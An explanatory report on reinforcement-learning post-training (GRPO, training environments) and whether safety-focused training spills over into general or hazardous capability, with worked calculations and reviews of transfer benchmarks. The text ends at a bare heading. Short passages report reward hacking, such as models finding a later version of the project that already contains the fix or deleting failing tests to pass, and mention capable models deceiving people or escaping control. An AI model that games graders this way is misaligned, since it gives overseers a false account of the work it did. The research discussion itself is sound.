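# Cross-domain transfer from targeted reinforcement learning and its safety side effects

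## How targeted reinforcement learning works and why safety training might raise general capability

Targeted reinforcement learning trains a language model to do better at a chosen kind of task. Common choices are solving mathematics problems, writing programs and fixing software bugs. Developers give the model many such tasks, score its attempts, and adjust it so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The training can also change how well the model does other kinds of task, which is called transfer. Transfer can be positive or negative. An example of positive transfer is when training on mathematics makes a model better at programming.

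Developers usually welcome positive transfer because it improves skills they didn't train for. But it can be a problem when the training is meant to improve safety. Some people who work on AI risk want developers to train models in skills that reduce that risk, such as patching vulnerable software or checking proofs. If this training also makes a model more capable in general, and so more capable of doing damage, it may improve safety less than intended, or even reduce it.

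### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine those probabilities. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers adjust the weights until the model is good at predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts and a good deal of programming. But it has only learned to continue text in a plausible way, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer.

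Supervised fine-tuning usually follows. Developers train the model to imitate example responses, which teaches it the form of a useful answer and some of its content. For the mathematics model in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek assembled 776,000 training examples, each a problem with a worked solution. Producing this many examples takes a lot of labour, and DeepSeek later argued in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model that copies human reasoning can do no better than the reasoning it copies.

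Reinforcement learning does not require worked solutions. The model writes its own attempts, and the developers supply only a score. DeepSeek tested this method alone by taking a pretrained model, skipping supervised fine-tuning, and rewarding it for correct answers in mathematics, coding and logic. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one try at each problem. However, the resulting model, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. It also had limited ability at writing and open-ended questions, which DeepSeek attributed to the narrow focus of the training.

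For the public version, DeepSeek therefore alternated the methods. It trained the model on a few thousand conversational examples, then used reinforcement learning on reasoning, then a larger round of supervised fine-tuning, and then more reinforcement learning with added rewards for helpful and harmless answers. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports about 800,000 samples for the larger fine-tuning round. Because a finished model has been through several kinds of training, it is hard to tell which one produced a given ability.

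### One task, eight attempts

An environment is a set of tasks and a way of scoring attempts at them, though the industry uses the term loosely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at laboratories and environment companies for the research organisation Epoch AI, describe an environment more narrowly as the actions available to the model and the setting in which it acts, such as a file system or a simulated website. In their description, a task consists of a prompt and a grader. Companies often build and sell environments and tasks together.

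In a common type of task, the model is prompted to fix a bug in a software project, and the grader runs the project's tests. The model can read files, edit them and run commands. It makes eight separate attempts, which differ because it draws each token at random according to its probabilities. If the tests pass after two attempts and fail after the other six, the grader gives the two successes a score of 1 and the failures a score of 0.

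The average score of the group is 0.25. The training program now works out how far each attempt lies above or below that average, a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (score − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

The standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are, is about 0.43. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.43, or about +1.73, and each failure has −0.25 ÷ 0.43, or about −0.58. The program then changes the weights slightly to make the tokens in the two successful attempts more probable and the tokens in the six failed ones less probable. It repeats this process on other tasks.

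DeepSeek introduced this procedure in *DeepSeekMath* as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). An older, widely used method trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves the memory and computation the second network would need. Researchers still use GRPO in 2026.

The rarer a success is, the larger its advantage. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been +2.65. If seven had succeeded, each would have had an advantage of +0.38, and the single failure −2.65. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the task. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that this holds however many of the attempts were wrong. Environment builders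 therefore have to set the difficulty so that some attempts succeed and others fail. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 attempts, and one source suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time.

Two mechanisms keep the updates small. Clipping removes the incentive to change an attempt's probability beyond a set ratio at once, and a penalty grows as the model's outputs drift from those of a reference copy. Small updates still add up over a long training run. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. It also replaced the reference copy with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far it drifted overall.

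Training on software repair can also affect the model's answers about chemistry or contract law, because the update changes the same weights that produce them. In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an attempt receives the same advantage. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that all correct attempts in a group also share one value, so a lucky guess is reinforced as much as a careful diagnosis. If both successful attempts began with a close reading of the error message, the update strengthens that habit along with the particular repair, and the habit is useful in many other tasks.

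### Where the scores come from

A score produced by an automatic check, as in the example, is a verifiable reward. When training R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model put its final answer to a mathematics problem in a fixed format so that a simple program could compare it with the correct one. DeepSeek checked the model's code by running it against prepared test cases.

Many things people want from a model, such as tact in a letter of condolence, have no such check. For these, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from preferences between responses and then scores new ones. The preferences are meant to be human ones, but a language model often makes the judgements. For its helpfulness reward model, DeepSeek collected 66,000 pairs of responses and had its earlier model DeepSeek-V3 judge each pair four times. A common compromise between the two kinds of reward is to have a language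 model check an answer against a written list of criteria.

A reward model only approximates what people want, and models learn to exploit its errors during training. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use reward models for R1's reasoning tasks. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had seen that longer exposure could lead to hacking. Automatic checks can also be exploited. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees described models that solved a software task by looking up later versions of the project that already contained the fix.

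### What developers pay for

The most often cited figure, reported by The Information in September 2025, is the more than $1 billion that Anthropic had discussed spending on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an undated analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was actually paying far less for coding and computer-use environments, in the tens of millions of dollars a year, with growth of three to five times likely into 2026. Sales figures suggest that the market is growing fast but don't establish its size. Mercor, a supplier of training data whose customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, reached $2 billion in annualised revenue in June 2026, up from $1 billion the year before, according to *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026). That total includes other expert work besides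 environments.

Barber and Denain found that a single task typically costs between $200 and $2,000, and that a contract often runs to six or seven figures per quarter. Computation costs far more. They cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on research and development computing in 2026.

Mathematics and coding were the first domains and are still the most common. Coding tasks remain in high demand, and office tasks such as filing expense reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records are growing fast. Mercor bought the start-up Deeptune in July 2026 for its imitations of programs such as Excel, Salesforce and Slack, in which models can practise. Mathematics may be becoming less popular. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to make but carry over less well to other abilities. This is an impression, not a measurement, but it suggests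 that some people in this market value tasks partly for how well they transfer.

### Training for safety skills

Another founder said that laboratories favour work that is valuable and easy to quantify. Protective skills may not rank high by that standard, but one case for training them anyway draws on differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. He argued that since it may be impossible to stop a dangerous technology, a society should try to speed up protective technologies and slow down harmful ones so that the protective ones arrive first. For example, a tool that repairs software flaws does more good if it is in use before a tool that exploits them.

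BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety and biosecurity, has applied the idea to the training of models. It estimates that about half of the evaluations companies publish with a new model measure general capabilities, such as coding and reasoning, and the other half measure dangerous ones, such as help with biological weapons. Tests of protective skills are missing. BlueDot wants companies to measure how well a model can assist with safety research, detect intruders in a network, speed up vaccine development or check facts. These are safety-relevant skills, which people want because they reduce risk.

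A test can easily be turned into a training environment, because its score can also serve as the reward. One of BlueDot's examples gives the model the genome of an unfamiliar pathogen and asks for the ten most relevant earlier papers, ranked by their usefulness for developing a vaccine. To find ideas, BlueDot recommends asking safety researchers to log every time an AI tool fails them over a couple of weeks. It expects laboratories to buy the resulting problems, perhaps starting with a batch of about 100. At the prices Barber and Denain report, that batch would cost between $20,000 and $200,000, which is very little for a frontier developer, so cost is unlikely to be what stops the proposal.

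The more serious difficulty is that the training may affect skills its designers did not target. *Safety and General Capabilities*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, uses the term "capabilities externalities" for the progress in general capability that safety research can cause by accident. BlueDot also warns against "general capabilities dressed up in safety language". In its example, getting better at programming in Python is a general capability, while getting better at using TransformerLens, a software library for examining the inner workings of language models, removes an obstacle to a specific kind of safety research.

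The contrast is a sensible guide to choosing tasks, but it is a less reliable prediction of what training will do, because TransformerLens is itself a Python library. A model that practises with it writes Python, reads Python error messages and corrects its own Python mistakes, and every successful attempt reinforces these skills along with knowledge of the library. We can only find out how much of the gain belongs to each by measuring it, and the tests have to include skills that the environment was never meant to teach.

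Spillover is the part of a training environment's effect that raises general or hazardous capability instead of the intended skill. Some spillover is probably unavoidable, but it need not defeat the purpose, since a better programmer is also a better safety researcher. Bostrom's strategy depends on the differential effect, which is how much more the training improves the protective skill than other capabilities. Whether the balance can turn negative depends on both the size of each kind of gain and the harm it can do.

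### Ability, hazardous ability and conduct

A model trained in an environment that rewards patching security flaws may become better at reading long programs and keeping track of a plan over many steps, and then do better on tests of mathematics or office work. This is a gain in general capability, which researchers measure across many benchmarks.

Training a model to patch security flaws may also make it better at attack, because both tasks require finding and understanding the flaw first. Hazardous capability, the ability to do serious harm directly, is worth measuring separately because it may not rise at the same rate as general capability. Average benchmark scores could rise modestly while the ability to write working exploits rises sharply or not at all.

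A model's conduct, such as whether it is honest and stays within its permissions, is distinct from what it can do. If the model in the patching environment finds that it can pass by deleting the failing test, a grader that misses the trick will reward it, and the model may then cheat in similar ways on tasks unrelated to software. A count of correct answers would not show the change. Greater ability does not guarantee better conduct either. *Safety and General Capabilities* observes that more capable language models are better at avoiding harmful answers, but that the same improvement in reasoning may also make them better at deceiving people. For R1, DeepSeek addressed conduct with a separate reward model, trained on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

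## When spillover outweighs the safety gain: a calculation

The amount of spillover needed to outweigh a safety gain depends on how dangerous extra general capability is and on what the developer would otherwise have done with the same compute.

Let ΔS be the change in the safety-relevant skill and ΔG the change in general capability. Both are differences between the model the developer ends up with and the model it would have had without the environment, when the same compute would have gone to some other use or to none. Let k be the harm from one unit of general capability, in units of the skill. If k is 2, one extra point of general capability does as much harm as two extra points of the skill do good. The differential effect is then

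D = ΔS − kΔG

A reversal occurs when D is below zero. Tests can measure ΔS and ΔG, for example as percentage-point changes on a patching benchmark for ΔS and on a broad set of other benchmarks for ΔG. Tests can't measure k, because it is a judgement about the world in which the model will be deployed.

### Four cases with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that two environments each raise a skill by 4 points and k is 2. The narrow one teaches a model to use a specialised tool for examining neural networks, and raises general capability by only 0.5 points. The broad one teaches a model to repair large programs, and raises general capability by 3 points.

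If the developer buys extra compute for the environment and does all its other training as planned, all of the spillover counts. D is then 4 − (2 × 0.5) = 3 for the narrow environment and 4 − (2 × 3) = −2, a reversal, for the broad one.

But a developer with a fixed budget has to drop one environment to add another. Suppose the narrow environment displaces one that would have added 1.0 to general capability, the broad environment displaces one that would have added 3.5, and neither displaced environment would have improved the skill. In both cases, general capability ends up 0.5 lower than it would have been, and D is 4 − (2 × −0.5) = 5.

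| Environment | Source of compute | ΔS | ΔG | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Added | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Broad | Added | 4 | 3 | −2 |
| Narrow | Taken from other training | 4 | 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5 | 5 |
| Broad | Taken from other training | 4 | 3 − 3.5 = −0.5 | 5 |

The broad environment has six times the spillover of the narrow one, yet with displacement they do equally well. The training an environment replaces can therefore matter more than its raw spillover. Partial displacement can be enough. If a fraction p of the broad environment's compute comes from the training it displaces, D is −2 + 7p, which is positive when p is above 2/7, or about 29%.

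Researchers often measure the effect of training by comparing a model before and after it. For the broad environment, this gives a ΔG of 3 regardless of what the developer would otherwise have done with the compute. That figure is right only if the compute would have gone unused, which seems unlikely at a company short of compute. A compute-matched baseline, a comparison model given the same amount of training on other data, is closer to the developer's real choice. Only one large test of safety training has used such a baseline, and even a matched comparison can mislead if the other data are unlike what the developer would have used.

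Displacement can also shrink the safety gain. The research organisation Forethought warns in its *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that investing in a useful application may only displace equivalent work that the market would have paid for. If another team would have built the same patching environment anyway, ΔS is close to zero. Forethought adds that the market may take a year or two to adjust, and that investors can choose applications with weak commercial incentives. By that standard, tools for examining neural networks look like a better choice than software repair, which has many paying customers.

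### Complications

The four cases treat the skill and general capability as separate, but a generally better model is often better at safety-relevant skills too. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) plots the accuracy of image classifiers against their ability to detect anomalies, meaning inputs unlike their training data. The more accurate classifiers tended to detect anomalies better, even though nobody had trained them to. The paper concludes that safety research should improve safety by more than ordinary progress would.

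If each point of general capability also raises the skill by 1 point, the training that the broad environment displaced would have added 3.5 points to the skill as well as to general capability. ΔS then falls from 4 to 0.5, and D from 5 to 1.5. For the narrow environment, D falls only from 5 to 4, because the training it displaced would have taught the model less. So when a broad environment looks as good as a narrow one, much of its apparent benefit may come from assuming that ordinary training does nothing for safety.

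Hazardous capability needs a term of its own. If ΔH is the change in a hazardous capability and h the harm from one unit of it, the formula becomes

D = ΔS − kΔG − hΔH

Here k must exclude any harm that h already covers. Suppose the broad environment teaches a model to patch flaws but also makes it 1 point better at writing exploits, and that h is 4. If this environment displaced training on office work, which would have taught nothing about exploits, D falls from 5 to 1. If the gain in exploit writing were 1.5 points, D would be −1. General benchmarks would not reveal this reversal, because the model scores slightly lower on them than it would have with the office-work training.

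A single total also leaves out timing. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), in *AI Tools for Existential Security*, argue that when AI is progressing fast, even a small speed-up could put a protective capability ahead of the dangerous one it is meant to counter. Suppose models will be able to exploit a certain class of flaw in twelve months and patch it in thirteen. If an environment brings patching forward by three months and exploitation by one, defenders will have their tool after ten months and attackers will have theirs after eleven. The defenders gain more from going first than the attackers gain from the spillover. Such a lead may not last. Developers have reported one short period in which a model was better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them.

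The hardest quantity to settle is k. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that greater capability can help safety as well as harm it. If it helps more than it harms, k is negative and spillover is a benefit. People can still reach the same decision without agreeing on the exact value of k. With added compute, the narrow environment is worth having if k is below 8, and the broad one if k is below about 1.3. With the displacement assumed in the table, both are worth having at any positive k.

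### Avoiding spillover altogether

One response to the uncertainty is to choose safety work that adds as little general capability as possible. Hendrycks and Mazeika set out this position in the 2022 paper by comparing two ways to improve on an existing model. One produces a model that is safer but no more capable, and the other produces a model that is both safer and more capable. They argue that only the first clearly reduces risk, because the extra capability of the second could help or harm.

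They recommend that researchers measure how a method affects general capability as well as its safety goal, and improve the ratio of safety to capability. More cautious researchers should aim for almost no effect on general capability. Sometimes this means dividing a goal into parts. For example, making a model more truthful can mean making it more accurate, better at judging how confident it should be, or more honest about what it believes. Greater accuracy is a gain in general capability, so they advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

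Hendrycks and Mazeika also answer the objection that some safety problems can only be studied with more capable models. They reply that many neglected problems don't require such models and that other researchers are already advancing general capability, so safety researchers can wait and use the results.

Under a strict rule against spillover, researchers could choose an environment with a lower D. An environment that raises the skill by 1 point with no spillover has an infinite ratio of safety to capability, but its D is only 1. The narrow environment, with a gain of 4 and a spillover of 0.5, has a D of 3 even on added compute, but the rule would exclude it. The rule would also exclude the broad environment when it replaces training that has a larger spillover, unless researchers measured its spillover against the training it replaced.

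The best argument for a strict rule anyway is that people may not estimate k and ΔG honestly. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* (2023), an essay from the AI company Conjecture, points out that people can gain money and prestige by advancing capability, so they can easily find plausible reasons to do it, and a single group can act without anyone else's consent. The essay therefore calls for overwhelming evidence before anyone advances capability for the sake of safety. A researcher who had worked on alignment at Google DeepMind commented that he had the opposite incentive, because his peers disapproved of capability work. Both accounts may be accurate for different workplaces. An environment company that sells to frontier laboratories probably feels the commercial pressure more strongly.

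### Spillover beside everything else developers do

Paul Christiano helped develop the reward-model form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). His aim was safety, but the work also helped make chatbots useful. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argued that capability gains from safety research are usually a small part of total progress, because safety researchers are few, they aren't trying to speed AI up, and each extra researcher adds less when many already work on the same problem. He allowed that the details of a particular case could show otherwise.

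A commenter thought ChatGPT was such a case. He guessed that its release in late 2022 had advanced AI development as much as $10 billion of investment would have, and he attributed most of that effect to RLHF. Christiano replied that supervised fine-tuning on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, which made the $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He guessed that such an increase would bring artificial general intelligence one or two weeks closer, and that the release as a whole had brought it one to four weeks closer. The commenter still expected a larger effect because he thought the $10 billion would speed up progress three to five times as much per dollar as other AI investment.

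These are two informed people's guesses about one unusually successful product, so they are weak evidence about a typical training environment. A batch of 100 tasks would surely have a much smaller effect than ChatGPT. But Christiano's argument depends on safety work being a small share of the total, and it would be weaker if a laboratory used a large share of its training compute for safety environments.

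The Conjecture essay objects that small gains compound. On a rising curve, it argues, a slight increase now could bring a catastrophe much closer, and the increases would add up if every safety researcher dismissed their own as small. Commenters checked the first claim against the simplest model of exponential growth, in which capability C grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dC/dt = rC

In this model, a one-off 1% increase in capability brings every later level forward by ln(1.01)/r. If capability doubles every year, that is about five days, whether the increase comes now or ten years from now. Capability is higher at every later date, but the time saved stays the same. One commenter noted that the "small" increase in the essay's graph equaled all the progress the rest of the field would make in a third to a half of the time remaining.

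Another commenter suggested that the claim might hold if growth were hyperbolic, which is faster than exponential. For instance, if the growth rate is proportional to C², capability becomes infinite at a finite date, and a 1% increase shortens the time left by about 1%. That is about 36 days if ten years remain and less than four days if one year remains, so early spillover does bring the date forward by more. No real quantity grows to infinity, but growth could be faster than exponential for a while if AI systems do more and more of the research that improves them.

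The commenters also debated whether it matters that others would have developed RLHF anyway. One argued that if so, Christiano's work had no benefit either. Christiano answered that most work in science and engineering mainly makes things happen sooner, so one has to weigh the costs and benefits of the earlier date. The formula is consistent with his answer, but it also shows that an earlier date alone can't make a harmful environment beneficial. If someone else would have built an identical environment six months later, the skill gain and the spillover both last for six months. D moves closer to zero, but its sign stays the same. For the sign to change, the rival environment would have to be different, for example by causing the same spillover without teaching the skill.

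Christiano also argued that if developers avoided RLHF, people would underestimate what AI systems could do, and progress would be slower at first and more abrupt later. A gap between what systems could do and what people get out of them is known as an overhang. If he is right, some spillover now makes later progress less sudden, and k is lower than it seems. *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* replies that closing an overhang is the same as discovering capabilities sooner. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning. A small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the technique for a few years before it spread. Laboratories then trained their models to reason this way, which made them significantly more capable. The example shows that an overhang can delay progress, but not whether the delay made the later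 advance more dangerous, which was Christiano's concern.

### Safety work that needs capable models

Some writers think safety research will depend on capable AI, which complicates the case for avoiding capability gains. *AI for AI safety* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes two feedback loops. In one, AI systems help build more capable AI systems. In the other, people use AI systems they can trust to make the next ones safer, for example by automating alignment research, forecasting risks or defending computer networks. If only the first loop benefits from large amounts of AI labour, Carlsmith expects systems to become too capable to control, unless developers hold back for a long time.

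Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically but not yet able to disempower humanity. He would rather slow development at that point than earlier, because people could then do safety work with much better tools. On this view, k changes as models improve. It might be low or even negative while models are too weak to help much with safety research, and very high once they are close to being able to escape control. An environment whose spillover is acceptable one year could be a bad choice two years later.

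Carlsmith wants people to direct capable systems towards safety, and he regards restraint on capability as extremely important even if automated research works, so this isn't a general defence of spillover. He isn't sure that the sweet spot exists or that it would last, and he accepts that people have reason to distrust a plan to race ahead and brake at the last moment. He has since joined Anthropic, as he discloses in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, where he speaks only for himself.

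As Carlsmith understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, thinks AI labour on alignment will be unhelpful or unsafe until people have made radical progress on the problem. They expect that progress to require humans with enhanced abilities, and probably a long pause in AI development while people develop those abilities. If they are right, training models to do alignment research would have a ΔS close to zero, and any spillover on added compute would make D negative.

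Forethought considers automated negotiation peripheral to AI progress. Such a tool might attract investment to AI, but it might also draw talented people away from more central work, and the net effect on the pace of AI is probably very small. Automating research in one field could speed up AI much more, because the methods may carry over to other fields. For applications like these, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole arrived later. The skills most promising for safety research may therefore be among those with the most spillover.

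Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt accept some spillover but would prefer measures of success that produce less of it. If two environments teach a skill equally well, a developer should therefore choose the one that produces less spillover.

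## Comparisons of released models

Many developers publish their models' weights, and the weights of the model they started from are often public too. Researchers can give both models the same tests and see what the extra training changed. This is the easiest way to look for transfer, and it covers far more training runs than a university group could afford to repeat. But nobody designed these models for comparison, so they differ in training data, method and starting point at once.

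### Mathematics models on other tests

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) used twelve benchmarks to test more than 20 open models that were strong in mathematics. Four of the benchmarks tested mathematics, and four tested other kinds of reasoning: graduate-level science (GPQA), programming (LiveCodeBench), planning (ACPBench) and healthcare exam questions (HeadQA). The remaining four needed little reasoning, and tested answering questions about a passage, following instructions, spotting false statements and applying common sense about time.

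A comparison of released models found that most had failed to transfer their gains in mathematics to other domains, and that the training method predicted transfer more consistently than model size or architecture. Models trained by reinforcement learning usually kept or improved their other skills, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning often lost some.

The detailed results for 15 models support this for tasks that need little reasoning. All nine fine-tuned models got worse at these tasks on average, while five of the six reinforcement-learning models got better. On the other reasoning tasks, however, eight of the nine fine-tuned models and all six reinforcement-learning models improved. One reinforcement-learning model, SimpleRL-7B, carried over less of its mathematical gain than eight of the nine fine-tuned models did. Transfer therefore failed mostly in conversation and instruction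 following, and much less in science or planning.

The two groups had different starting points. Seven of the nine fine-tuned models started from models that already followed instructions well, while the six reinforcement-learning models started from plain pretrained models, whose scores had less room to fall. For example, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 80.0% to 47.7% on the instruction-following test after fine-tuning, while SimpleRL-7B rose from 47.4% to 48.4%. Their final scores were similar, but the comparison shows a large loss for the first and a small gain for the second.

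Some of the losses are also too large to be losses of knowledge. On the test of spotting false statements, OpenThinker2-7B fell from 64.6% to 0.1%, though guessing would get about half the answers right. The model was probably reasoning at length where the grading program expected a short answer. This is a nuisance to users, but it is weak evidence of what the model can do, and someone who wanted to misuse the model could still read the long answer.

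### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer in a single number. For each benchmark, they take the change in score as a fraction of the starting model's score, and then average these fractions over a group of benchmarks:

ΔR = average of (score after − score before) ÷ score before

The Transferability Index for other reasoning is this average for the other reasoning benchmarks divided by the average for mathematics:

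TI = 100% × ΔR(other reasoning) ÷ ΔR(mathematics)

An index of 100% means that the other skills improved by the same proportion as mathematics, and an index of zero means that they didn't improve on average. A second index measures this transfer for the tasks that need little reasoning.

Because the changes are proportional, a benchmark on which the starting model did very badly can dominate the average. This happened with a model that Huan and colleagues trained themselves, by reinforcement learning on mathematics, for a controlled experiment. It started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its scores on the other reasoning tasks were:

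| Benchmark | Before | After | Proportional gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 35% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 37% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 511% |
| HeadQA (healthcare) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 7% |

The four gains average 148% and the average gain in mathematics was 176%, so the index is about 84%, but the paper reports 79.6%. Without the planning benchmark, the average gain falls to 26% and the index to 15%.

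The planning test is multiple choice, and 10.7% is worse than random guessing. Huan and colleagues also trained two models by supervised fine-tuning, on solutions that a larger Qwen model had written with or without long reasoning first. These two scored 68.6% and 69.3% on the planning test, slightly higher than the reinforcement-learning model. Much of the jump probably came from learning to answer in a form that the grading program could read, since three different kinds of training produced nearly the same score.

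| Training | Published index | Recomputed | Without ACPBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 79.6% | 83.9% | 15.0% |
| Fine-tuning, with long reasoning | 68.6% | 85.7% | −0.5% |
| Fine-tuning, without long reasoning | 741.5% | 741.5% | −24.9% |

The published 68.6% matches that model's planning score, so it may be a copying error. The 741.5% is arithmetically correct but misleading. It is the model's 134% gain in other reasoning divided by its gain in mathematics, which averaged only 18%. The index can therefore make a model that learns almost no mathematics appear to transfer it extremely well.

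Removing the planning benchmark strengthens the case for reinforcement learning over fine-tuning, because only the reinforcement-learning model still shows positive transfer. But the transfer is much smaller than the published index indicates. The model gained an average of 26.2 percentage points in mathematics and 9.5 on the three remaining reasoning benchmarks.

The index for tasks that need little reasoning has a similar weakness. The paper reports an index of 29.3% for the reinforcement-learning model, but most of that comes from a reading-comprehension benchmark, where the model's score rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without that benchmark, the index is about 5%. The two fine-tuned models' scores fell sharply on these tasks, so it is fair to conclude that reinforcement learning did less damage, but not that it improved performance broadly.

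A low starting score can also inflate the index for released models. General-Reasoner-Qwen3-14B, which was trained from the same pretrained model with reinforcement learning, has the highest published index of the 15, at 262.9%. Its planning score rose from 10.7% to 75.0%, and without that benchmark its index would be about 31%. The formula also fails when a starting score is zero, as it was on both AIME tests for two of the pretrained models.

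### Eighteen models on sixteen benchmarks

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, looked only at reinforcement learning. They searched 466 popular reasoning models on Hugging Face for those trained with reinforcement learning on publicly disclosed data, then added some related models of other sizes, for a total of 18. They tested each model and its starting model on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, medicine, law, finance and fact-checking. On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they were trained on and lost 3.19 points in the others.

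Individual models differed enormously, as four of them show:

| Model | Trained on | In-domain change | Out-of-domain change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 |
| Skywork-o1 8B | Mathematics and code | +6.96 | −26.41 |
| OREAL-7B | Mathematics | −0.41 | +8.44 |
| Absolute Zero Coder 14B | Code | +25.01 | +24.34 |

Eight of the 18 models got worse even in the domains they were trained on. Twelve got worse out-of-domain, and six got better. Three models lost more than 20 points out-of-domain. Excluding those three and Absolute Zero Coder 14B reduces the average out-of-domain loss from 3.19 points to 0.3, so the typical effect in this sample was small.

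Some of the extreme cases depend on how Hu and colleagues averaged the scores, because they weighted each benchmark by the number of questions answered. Absolute Zero Coder 7B, which was trained on programming tasks it generated itself, improved from 11.4% to 80.1% on a test of school mathematics and from 22.8% to 76.1% on checking statements against tables. But it fell from 61.7% to 17.5% on a legal benchmark with a very large weight. Hu and colleagues therefore report an out-of-domain loss of 23.31 points for this model, or 38.80 in another table. If its nine out-of-domain benchmarks were weighted equally, the model would show a gain of about 14 points.

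Answer formats also distort these comparisons, and they can create apparent gains as easily as apparent losses. In the table-checking test, every statement is either true or false, so guessing would score about 50%. Skywork-o1 fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on this test, while the model that became Absolute Zero Coder 14B started at 4.3% and rose to 64.7%. Because 7.1% and 4.3% are far below chance, neither change can be mainly due to a change in the ability to read tables.

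The training data and starting models make it even harder to find the cause of a change. Four of the 18 models trained on both mathematics and code, so an improvement in programming could come from either. Five started from the same small model, which DeepSeek had already trained to imitate R1's reasoning, so they don't provide five independent results. The models also differ in reinforcement-learning algorithm and length of training. Hu and colleagues acknowledge these problems, so they trained additional models under controlled conditions.

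The results by domain suggest that skills transfer more readily between some domains than others. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.18 points in mathematics and 4.77 in programming. Those trained only on code gained 9.49 points in programming and 15.44 in mathematics. Across models trained on mathematics, code or both, the average change on the medical, legal, financial and fact-checking benchmarks was −0.27 points. The code figures include the Absolute Zero models, so their exact size means little, but the contrast with law and medicine is plausible.

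The two surveys appear to disagree. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning usually helped outside mathematics, whereas Hu and colleagues found that it did slight harm on average. A likely reason is that they started from different models. Huan and colleagues' reinforcement-learning models all began as plain pretrained models, which often fail to answer questions in the expected form, so almost any training on questions can help them. Hu and colleagues mostly avoided such models. A frontier developer adding a safety environment would be training a model that already answers questions well, so Hu and colleagues' sample is the closer comparison, although its models were far smaller.

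Neither survey can supply the ΔG that the calculation of the differential effect requires, because neither has a compute-matched baseline.

### A common factor behind benchmark scores

Another approach is to compare many models and see which scores rise together. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which are 1 when two benchmarks put models in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and almost as high, at 0.68, for benchmarks in different categories. A model that is good at mathematics is usually good at programming too.

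Researchers can summarise this pattern with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, called the first component. If this component accounts for most of the variation, a single number describes a model fairly well. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it accounted for about half of the variation and had positive weights on all the main benchmarks.

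More recent analyses found a stronger common factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance among 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks studied. The scores came from a public leaderboard from July 2026. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times.

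Much of this factor may reflect the passage of time. Newer models tend to be better at everything because developers have improved their data, methods and computing power together. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the variation in the factor. Adjusting for date reduced the factor's share of the benchmarks' shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but this estimate is so uncertain that the data are consistent with no drop at all. Zhu also warns that the adjustment removes real progress, so the lower figure isn't necessarily more accurate.

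A single factor also misses some detail. Four of Zhu's benchmarks imitate paid work, such as handling banking requests or using a computer terminal. A model's average score on the other benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in these four, and three factors explained 81%. In Epoch AI's data, a second component distinguished models that were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the "Claudiness" in the title.

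### Which safety measures rise with capability

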